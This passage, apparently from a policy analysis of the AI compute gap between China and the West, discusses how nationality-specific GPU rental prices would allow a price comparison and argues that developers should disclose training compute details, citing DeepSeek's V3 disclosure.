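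Rental prices broken down by customer nationality would make the price test possible for both China and Europe. They would need to cover the same chip, contract length and date, since a five-year contract for 10,000 chips costs less per chip per hour than a week's rental of eight. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly rental prices for the A100, H100 and B200, drawn from cloud providers, marketplaces and contract surveys. The index combines these sources into one price per chip, so it can't show whether Chinese or European customers pay more.

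Developers could publish each model's training compute, the type and number of chips, the chip-hours and the number format. DeepSeek did this for V3 in a few pages. The same information about GPT-5 would replace an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of thirty, and would help measure the gap more than another Chinese disclosure would. Developers would also have to say how many chips they had in total and how they used the rest during the run, since a developer with many chips may still train a model on only a few of them.
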